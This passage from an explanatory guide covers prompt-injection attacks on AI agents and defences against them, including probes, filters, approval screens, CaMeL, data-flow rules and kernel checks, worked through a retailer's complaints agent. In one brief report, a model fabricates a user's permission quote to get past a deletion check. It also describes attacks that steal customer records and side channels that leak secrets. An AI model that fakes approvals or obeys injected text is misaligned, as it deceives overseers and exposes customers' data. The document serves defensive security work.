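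This means that a model can carry signs of an attack in its internal numbers and still obey the attacker. Dong and colleagues therefore used the probe to trigger a warning. When its score passes a threshold, software inserts a short reminder about injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning, and repeats it for the next three turns. They compared this with a simpler defence that adds a reminder to every tool result:

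| Model | Measure | No defence | Reminder on every result | Probe and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Attacks that succeeded | 47.2% | 18.2% | 2.9% |
| | Harmless tasks completed | 65.6% | 68.0% | 69.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | Attacks that succeeded | 44.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| | Harmless tasks completed | 70.6% | 66.3% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Attacks that succeeded | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
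| | Harmless tasks completed | 92.4% | 89.0% | 89.7% |

For Qwen3.5-27B, the simple reminder worked almost as well as the probe, but the probe made a larger difference for the other two models. Limiting the warnings also helped, because Qwen3.5-27B completed only 82.4% of its harmless tasks when the researchers inserted one at every turn.

A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the model's internal activations. But Dong and colleagues fed conversations from other models into the small Qwen3-8B, and a probe on Qwen3-8B detected attacks about as well as probes on the original models. The retailer could therefore run a small open model purely as a detector.

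### When the attacker adapts to the defence

Most of the good results above come from tests that used existing attacks. Defences do much worse against adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned to beat the particular defence in place.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested 12 published defences, including specially trained models, spotlighting and several classifiers. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence with automated search and also recruited human testers, and they broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. They assumed an attacker who knows the defence and spends considerable effort on beating it. Most companies won't face such an attacker, but a thief who wants a large customer database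 has reason to make that effort.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Bhagwatkar and colleagues put two filters, which they called firewalls, between an agent and its tools. One removed unnecessary details from what the agent sent to a tool, and the other removed suspicious instructions from what came back. On four public benchmarks, including AgentDojo, this simple setup cut attack success to zero or the lowest rate possible. The researchers took this partly as evidence that the benchmarks were flawed, and they found weak attacks, programming errors and faulty scoring in them. They then showed that stronger attacks could get past their own firewalls.

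Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card shows that an attack's success depends heavily on the attacker, even on the same kind of work. In programming tasks, the replayed competition attacks had a 0.3% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. Gray Swan trains its automated attacker, Shade, on the test scenarios by having it attack older Claude models. Shade then gets 200 attempts at each of 40 programming scenarios. One version succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1. A second version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.87%.

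Anthropic ran the second version with and without an input filter that checks tool results. All the models in the table had extended reasoning switched on.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no filter | With filter | Scenarios breached at least once, no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
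| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the filter stopped roughly four out of five attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. It hardly changed the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded, because 200 attempts were enough to get past both layers. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since real attackers don't know the exact situation in advance and risk discovery with each attempt.

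When a separate classifier suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 concerns hacking, the system passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. This does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that were passed on, because those may have been the most effective ones. Customers use the combined system, so they are exposed to its weakness in any case.

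The probes have not yet been tried against an attacker who can see their scores and rewrite the text to lower them, which would be a harder test. Dong and colleagues had another model rewrite attacks until they fooled the agent, and the probes still told poisoned text from clean almost perfectly, but the rewriting wasn't aimed at the probes. They also tried adding a sentence telling the model not to register the attack internally, which had little effect. The evidence that the warning reduces attack success has a similar limit, since it comes from AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

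### Five genuine complaints a day

Filters also block some harmless text. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of genuine messages, a retailer that receives 500 complaints a day will lose about five of them. Unless someone reviews the blocked messages, those customers will get no answer.

A filter that checks every tool result has more chances to make a mistake. The complaints agent normally reads one complaint and one customer record per case, so the filter would run 1,000 times and raise about ten false alarms a day.

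False alarms also make it harder to notice real attacks. Suppose the retailer checks only the complaints, one hostile complaint arrives each week, and the filter catches 95% of hostile ones:

| False-positive rate | Genuine complaints blocked per day | False alarms for each real attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 184 |
| 1% | 5 | 37 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 4 |

At a 1% rate, the employee who reviews the alarms would see one real attack among about 38 alarms. The retailer can raise the threshold so that the filter flags only very suspicious text, but the filter will then miss more attacks. Many genuine complaints contain what a filter looks for, such as urgent demands, references to company policy and requests to send something to a new address.

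Published tests can hide this problem. Rahman and Kim tried a separate detector that caught all their disguised attacks with no false alarms, but they had designed those attacks to fool the agent, not the detector. Roughly a fifth of the examples in Dong and colleagues' data contained an attack, whereas in the retailer's queue it would be one in 3,500.

### What a person has to see before approving

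Whether human approval stops the leak depends on what the screen shows. An employee who reads the full text of a reply containing 50 strangers' addresses would almost certainly stop it, but probably wouldn't if the screen showed only a request to approve the reply to a complaint about a late parcel.

An approval request for a reply should show the recipient's exact address and the complete message, with every link written out and any invisible characters made visible. It should also show which complaint led to the reply and which customer records the agent opened. If the complainant has one record and the agent opened 50, the approver needs to know. Ordinary software should gather these facts from the tool calls. The agent's explanation is unreliable because the attacker may have influenced it, as when Reco's test agent described an unauthorised search as a check for existing business.

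Approving each search is harder than approving each reply. A search for all customers in one town could be an attack, or an attempt to find a customer who misspelled their own name. A reviewer might be able to tell which from the full log of the agent's actions, but in a long task the log soon becomes too long for anyone to check.

The software also has to collect the approval directly from the user, rather than rely on the agent to report it. While monitoring internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the model needed a user's explicit permission to delete something. The model supplied a quotation the user had never written, and the check accepted it. No attacker was involved. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

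The approval screen can leak data. If a draft reply contains an image whose address includes stolen data, the employee's browser may request the image as soon as the draft appears, sending the data out before the employee can click "reject". The retailer should show drafts as plain text and load no external content.

Even a good approval screen doesn't ensure that people read it. If an employee spent 30 seconds on each of 500 replies a day, the checks would take more than four hours. With one hostile complaint a week, someone who approved everything without reading would make the right decision 99.97% of the time, so they would come to see reading as pointless. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. Because of it, approval is more useful for rare actions, such as a reply to an address that isn't in the customer's record, than for every message.

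Some companies now use software for part of this job. Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its programming tool, where a classifier decides whether to block potentially dangerous actions. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, reports that when Anthropic replayed cases in which a model had misbehaved, dedicated monitors blocked between 96% and 100% of them. A classifier doesn't get tired, but the test used recorded cases that nobody had rewritten to get past the monitors.

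### Is 95% detection a failing grade?

In his essay on the lethal trifecta, Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web application security this is "very much a failing grade". Nobody would accept parameterised queries that stopped SQL injection only 95% of the time. If each attempt is independent and the model obeys everything that passes the filter, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

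Supporters of layered defences reply that no one has an equivalent of parameterised queries for language models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Several imperfect layers can still make an attack slow and easy to notice. David C likewise advises making successful attacks rarer and less harmful.

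Suppose the retailer's model obeys 1% of hostile complaints, and the retailer adds a filter that stops 95% of those that would have worked. If the model and the filter fail independently, the success rate falls to 0.05%. An attacker who sends ten complaints a day would then need about 139 days for an even chance of success, instead of a week. If the filter also flags 95% of all hostile complaints, it would raise about 1,300 correct alarms in that time and roughly 700 false ones. The retailer would very likely notice the campaign and could block it.

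This calculation assumes that the attacker tests attacks on the retailer's own system, not privately on a copy of the same model and filter. The model and filter may also share weaknesses, since text that gets past the model as a routine request may get past the filter in the same way. The Shade results suggest that a filter blocks many of a well-prepared attacker's attempts, but that the attacker eventually gets through.

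Layered defences are therefore useful against careless or copied attacks, which probably make up most of those a retailer will receive. Willison's objection is strongest when a company treats a filter as a reason to give its agent broad access. Missing one attack in 20 is tolerable if a malicious complaint can reach only the complainant's own record, but not if it can reach all 200,000 records, because a patient attacker could eventually get the whole customer list.

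## Which designs protect the data even when the model is deceived?

A company can also assume that an attacker will eventually deceive the model, and build the surrounding software so that the deception exposes no data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) bases such designs on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The agent's answers count as actions too, because a link in an answer can leak data and a hostile answer can influence another agent. The complaints agent breaks this principle every time it opens a complaint, because it still has its lookup and reply tools afterwards.

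### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an agent that follows the principle:

| Pattern | What the agent may do | What it may not do | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Match a request to an action on a fixed list | See the result of the action | Which listed action runs |
| Plan-then-execute | Choose its tool calls, then run them and read the results | Add or replace calls after reading | The content of a planned call |
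| Map-reduce | Give each document to a separate model without tools, then combine the answers | Let one document affect how a model reads another | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | Plan with one model and read untrusted text with another | Show the text to the planning model, or give the reading model tools | The values the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | Write a program that calls tools and reading models | Change the program once data arrives | The values the program handles |
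| Context-minimisation | Use a request to choose an action, then delete the request | Let the request shape the wording of the answer | The choice of action |

An action-selector works like a telephone menu that understands ordinary sentences. When a customer asks about a delivery, the model picks "send a link to the last order" from the developer's list, and conventional software carries out that action.

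Plan-then-execute allows more freedom. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the assistant commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. Malicious text in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can alter the email's contents.

This pattern would be too weak to protect the complaints agent. The agent normally opens a complaint, searches the customer records and sends a reply, and the attacker who obtained 50 records needed no other steps. The hostile instructions only had to change what the agent searched for and what it wrote.

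Map-reduce suits a large number of similar documents. To find this month's invoices, for example, an agent can send each file to a separate model, which answers only yes or no. A hostile file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect the other files.

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. One model reads untrusted text and another plans the actions. If the reading model finds an email address in a stranger's message, for example, ordinary software stores the address under a name such as `VAR`. The planning model can then ask the software to send an email to `VAR` without seeing the address. Code-then-execute extends this idea to a whole program.

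Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate context-minimisation with a car dealer's chatbot. A customer asks it for a quote and adds instructions to grant a large discount. The system turns the request into a database search, deletes the request and writes the quote from the search results alone.

### A SQL agent and a furniture shop's chatbot

Two of the paper's ten case studies are close to the retailer's situation. One is an agent that answers business questions, such as how salaries vary within a department. It writes a SQL query, reads the rows, writes Python code to analyse them and tries again if the answer looks incomplete. Because the agent reads the rows, anyone who can get text into the database can send it instructions.

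In the safer version, the model writes the query and the Python analysis code but never reads the rows. Hostile text passes through the code as data, and no model acts on it. However, the agent can no longer check the rows to judge whether they answer the question. The code also has to run in a sandbox, and even then its output could reveal data that the person asking should not see. The pattern doesn't limit what that person can access, so the database still needs its own permissions.

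The other case is a chatbot for a furniture retailer that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worry mostly about the customer's own message, since an attacker can trick a customer into pasting in a hostile prompt. They consider three designs:

- A classifier rejects questions that aren't about furniture. An attacker can get round it by adding a furniture question to the hostile one.
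- An action-selector accepts only requests that resemble an approved list. It wrongly blocks honest requests that the developers didn't foresee.
- Context-minimisation removes the customer's message before the model formats the answer, so the message can't make the model add a malicious link.

For actions on orders, they recommend that the customer log in, or that the software deny the model access to anyone else's data for the whole session. This protects the customer database more than the choice among the three designs does, because it works however the model behaves.

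### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, builds on the code-then-execute pattern and adds checks on where each piece of data may go. Suppose an employee of the retailer asks it to tell the customer behind complaint 318 when their parcel will arrive. Following the account by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL would work like this:

1. Plan. A privileged model receives the employee's request and a description of the tools, but not the complaint. It writes a short Python program that opens the complaint, finds the order number in it, looks up the order and emails the delivery date to the customer.

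2. Execution. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the text of the complaint in a variable that the privileged model never sees.

3. Reading. To find the order number, the program calls a quarantined model. This model reads the complaint but has no tools, so it can only return a value.

4. Labelling. The interpreter attaches a label to each value, recording where it came from and who may receive it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.

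5. Policy check. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the rules for that tool. A rule for email might forbid sending private data to anyone without the right to read it.

The fixed plan prevents an attacker from adding new actions, but the labels and policies are needed to protect the data used in planned ones. If complaint 318 asks for 50 other customers' addresses, the program has no step that would fetch them, and the complaint can't add one. The attacker could still deceive the quarantined model into returning someone else's order number. The program would then look up the wrong order, and only the policy check could stop the email.

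When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on every agent in their tests, attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time against any model, compared with up to 36.1% without CaMeL. They set no policies, so the reduction came from the fixed plans alone.

CaMeL also completes fewer tasks. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) put its completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. They attributed many of the failures to CaMeL treating all untrusted data as equally risky. Both work for SentinelAI, a company that proposes improvements to the design. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

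Most of these failures happened because the model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can read a result and take another step if it needs one. In some trials, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's results in advance, because the program must handle results that the model hasn't seen.

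*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed half as many AgentDojo banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off. Someone also has to write a policy for every tool, and Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They add that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls.

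### Gaps in CaMeL's guarantee

CaMeL treats the employee's request as trusted, so it offers no protection if an attacker persuades the employee to paste in a hostile prompt. It also can't ensure that permitted text is true. A complaint can still mislead the quarantined model, and an employee may believe the resulting summary.

Garby and colleagues found a subtler problem in the labels. Suppose a customer's account balance is secret. CaMeL correctly blocks a program that sends an email if the balance is high, because the email would reveal the secret. But a program can reveal it indirectly by setting two variables to "true", changing the first to "false" if the balance is high, and then changing the second to "false" only if the first is still "true". The second variable therefore stays "true" only if the balance is high.

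CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the second variable never changes and keeps its public label. CaMeL then lets the program send an email whenever the second variable is "true", so anyone who receives the email knows that the balance is high. An outsider would find it hard to get such a program written, since the privileged model works from the trusted request, but the example shows that the labels can be wrong.

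CaMeL also reruns programs that fail, and the code that reruns them doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers would identify a balance of up to about a million pounds. Tallam and Miller list other indirect signals, such as how long a program takes or how many requests it makes.

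To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every operation carries the labels along. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that secret data can't affect what an outsider sees, except through whether a program finishes or through exemptions the programmer writes explicitly. An agent built in this language completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof covers how labels are tracked, but not whether a developer chose the right labels or exemptions for a particular company.

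### Data-flow rules inside the database

CaMeL tracks data between tool calls, but a single SQL query can combine thousands of rows. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers and colleagues propose that the database enforce data-flow control itself. Their rules apply to provenance, the record of which stored rows contributed to each row of the query's result.

Such a rule can express restrictions that row-level security can't. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a hospital doctor who may read customer profiles and health records separately, but may combine them only if a consent record exists. Another rule could prevent any row belonging to customer B from contributing to an answer for customer A.

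Summers and colleagues suggest protecting against prompt injection by giving every table a column that records whether each row has been sanitised. Text from users and agents starts out as unsanitised, and the database drops any result row that unsanitised text contributed to. The agent can then write any query without receiving a stranger's raw text. The protection depends on how rows get marked as sanitised, and if a filter marks them, any text it wrongly marks as sanitised will reach the agent. The rule also wouldn't suit the complaints agent, because it would hide every new complaint.

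Recording full provenance can make a query between 20% and 10,000 times slower. Summers and Wu's system, Passant, avoids this slowdown by rewriting each query so that the database checks the rule while it computes the answer. In tests on five database engines, the rewriting added almost no time. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports the same result.

Passant checks one query at a time, which would not be enough to stop the Supabase leak. The assistant read the tokens with one query and wrote them out with another. Between the two, the tokens existed only as text in the model's context, so the second query would have looked like an ordinary message when it reached the database.

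*Environment Steering*, a later project by Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), extends the rules to whole tasks. It stores the inputs and outputs of every tool call as rows in database tables. When the agent tries to call a tool, the software treats the call as a new row and checks where its values came from. If the call breaks a rule, the software blocks it and reports the broken rule and the permitted sources to the agent.

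In one example, a user asks an agent to buy the same shirt again. During checkout, the agent opens an email for a verification code and finds an advertisement telling it to buy diet pills too. Buying the pills looks like any other purchase, but it breaks a rule that the product number must come from the user's order history, because this one came from the email.

The researchers compared this approach with nine other defences, including CaMeL, on AgentDyn, a harder successor to AgentDojo. With the open model Qwen3 235B, their agent completed 61% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. Each of the other defences either let many attacks succeed or left the agent completing far fewer tasks. Compared with an undefended agent, task completion rose by 6.5% when the software explained each violation, but fell by 10.5% when it gave only a generic warning and by 36.2% when it ended the task at the first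 violation.

The 0% comes from one standard attack, which nobody adapted to the defence. Some AgentDyn documents contain both a hostile instruction and information the task needs, so the source of a value doesn't show whether it is safe. For those documents, the rules use a language model to check whether the text contains instructions for the agent, and an attacker might deceive that model too.

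### Checks in the operating system

Some agents run commands directly on a computer, where they can read files and contact servers without going through a database. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a defence for such agents. Argus works in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files or make connections.

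Argus reads the user's request from the keyboard or the command line, where a web page can't write, and works out which files and servers the task needs. It pauses risky operations, such as sending data over the network, until it has checked them. It also marks any process that reads passwords or keys, and every process that receives data from it. A marked process may send data freely only to destinations in the user's request. If an operation fails the check, Argus stops only the process responsible, so the agent can try another way.

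The researchers tested Argus on 126 attacks with real commands. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of five runs.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | With Argus | Tasks completed with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 97.6% |

Many attacks still succeed because the kernel can detect what a program does but not why. Reading a file or opening a web page is a normal part of most tasks. When the user's request and the fixed rules don't determine whether a risky operation is allowed, Argus uses a small language model to check whether the operation fits the task. Argus did best against attacks that ran unusual commands and worst against those that resembled ordinary work.

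On GPT-5.1, CaMeL allowed 45.2% of the same attacks and completed only 77.0% of the tasks. This comparison is a little unfair to CaMeL, since some of the attacks were in the user's request, which CaMeL trusts by design. Kashyap and colleagues also wrote the benchmark.

Argus would do little for the complaints agent. Stealing 50 records takes one connection to the retailer's database and another to its mail server, and the agent needs both for its normal work. The kernel can't detect that the reply contains other people's addresses. A kernel-level defence suits an agent that runs programs, because it can stop a process that has read a password file from contacting an unfamiliar server.

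### The complaints agent with 60 possible answers

The retailer can combine map-reduce and the action-selector to make the theft impossible even if every complaint deceives the model. Customers now log in before they complain about an order. The rest works as follows:

1. The website attaches a complaint number and the customer number from the login. The customer can't type or change either.
2. A model without tools or access to customer records reads the complaint in a new context. It returns one of 12 categories, such as "late parcel", and one of five severities.
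3. Ordinary code checks the answer. If it isn't one of the 60 permitted combinations, the complaint goes to staff.
4. The code runs one fixed query for that customer's orders, using the customer number from the login. Row-level security provides a second barrier in case the code has a bug.
5. The code picks the prepared reply for the category, fills in the order details and sends it to the address in the customer's record.
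6. At the end of the day, the code counts the complaints in each category and writes the digest.

People without an account can still use the form, but they get a standard acknowledgement and the code looks nothing up for them.

Suppose the attacker now submits the complaint that once extracted 50 records, and it fully deceives the model. The complaint's text stays with this model, which has no records to copy and no tool to fetch them. If the model writes out the attacker's request instead of choosing a category, the check in step 3 rejects the answer. If it chooses a category, the attacker receives a prepared reply about their own order.

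This is no longer strictly an agent, because no model calls a tool. If the retailer wanted a model to plan follow-up work, it could give that model the complaint's category and severity but not its text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach. The model that reads untrusted text may pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list.

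Researchers tested this design on agents for shopping, scheduling and fixing software bugs. The shopping agent, for example, never reads product reviews. A separate model turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. No injected instructions succeeded in any of the three cases.

How much can an attacker send into the trusted part of the retailer's system? A choice among 60 outcomes carries

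*log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits*

per complaint. An instruction of 100 characters needs about 657 bits if each character is one of the 95 on an ordinary keyboard, so the attacker would have to spread it over more than 110 complaints. Even then nothing would happen, because the code only adds up the categories and never turns them back into text. A planning model might decode a long series of numbers, however, and for that reason Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of any list it receives.

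### When a free-text summary crosses as well

Staff might want more detail than the counts give and ask for a sentence about each complaint. If the reading model could add a 200-character summary, it could pass on up to about 1,300 bits, more than 200 times as much as before. The switch to free text matters more than the added capacity, because a single sentence can carry an instruction.

If the code shows the summary only to staff, as plain text, the customer database stays safe. The summary can still mislead staff, for example by giving them the attacker's phone number to call.

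If a follow-up agent with the old lookup tool reads the summary, the original attack works again, as it did through Monday's digest. The check in step 3 can't prevent this because it only confirms that the summary has no more than 200 characters, not that it is harmless.

Binding the lookup to the customer's login would still limit the theft to the attacker's own record. But the attacker could misuse any other tool the follow-up agent has, for instance to get a refund. If the retailer wants summaries, its code should send them to the staff's screen without showing them to another model, as in the dual LLM pattern.

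### Errors that the design does not prevent

Strangers can still distort the digest. If the retailer normally gets 20 complaints a day at the highest severity, an attacker who sends ten more raises the figure by half, and staff may spend the morning on the wrong problem. An invented story about a dangerous product would probably achieve this without prompt injection. Jacob and colleagues say their method does not prevent false information, and a fake review can still earn a high score. The retailer can reduce the damage by counting each customer only once a day.

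Software will also enforce a badly written policy. The retailer's original rule allowed replies only to the address on the complaint, which the attacker had typed. The new design could also fail if the code automatically refunded every "missing item" complaint at severity five. An attacker would then need only that category and severity, which 5.9 bits can encode. The retailer therefore has to check that each of the 60 outcomes is acceptable even if a stranger chooses it.

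Companies can have a model write the policies, but some rules may be too strict or too loose. In *Environment Steering*, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of the rules from a few examples, and the researchers checked them by hand. Some rules were so strict that they blocked safe actions when the agent ran on Kimi K2.5, which completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than it did without the defence. Summers and colleagues acknowledge that other rules may have been too permissive or missing. Loose rules are harder to notice because they don't cause complaints as strict ones do, and a company may discover one only when someone exploits it.

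The hardest tasks are those in which the untrusted text has to determine the action. A user may ask an assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants, and the assistant can't know what to search for without reading the email. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent partly avoids this problem. It receives the file name, line number and type of bug, then examines the code without reading the report. This works if the report fits those fields. If a customer asks the retailer to leave a parcel with a neighbour until Thursday, the request fits none of the 12 categories, so a person has to read the complaint.

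### Do these designs remove the flexibility that companies pay for?

Most of these designs fix in advance what can happen, but companies buy agents partly to handle requests nobody anticipated. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers and colleagues object that the six patterns restrict an agent to predefined database queries, so developers would have to predict all the data future tasks will need.

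Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they ask which useful agents a company can build safely today. Their design patterns deliberately prevent agents from doing arbitrary tasks.

Other researchers hope to keep more of that ability. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the strongest models' ability less than the average, presumably because those models write better plans. Data-flow control goes further by letting the agent choose its own steps and checking each one as it happens. On AgentDyn, the agent with such checks completed more tasks than an undefended one because the checks' explanations also returned it to its task after an attack diverted it. But someone still has to write the rules, and predicting which flows of data are dangerous may be no easier than predicting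 which queries people will need.

The objection is strongest for an assistant that employees use for open-ended research or analysis. It is weaker for the complaints agent, which does much the same job 500 times a day. The retailer would lose replies tailored to each complaint and the search that finds customers who misspell their names. If one complaint in ten fitted none of the categories, staff would have to answer 50 a day. At five minutes each, that would take just over four hours, as long as approving all 500 replies at 30 seconds each, but staff would spend the time on the complaints that need a person.
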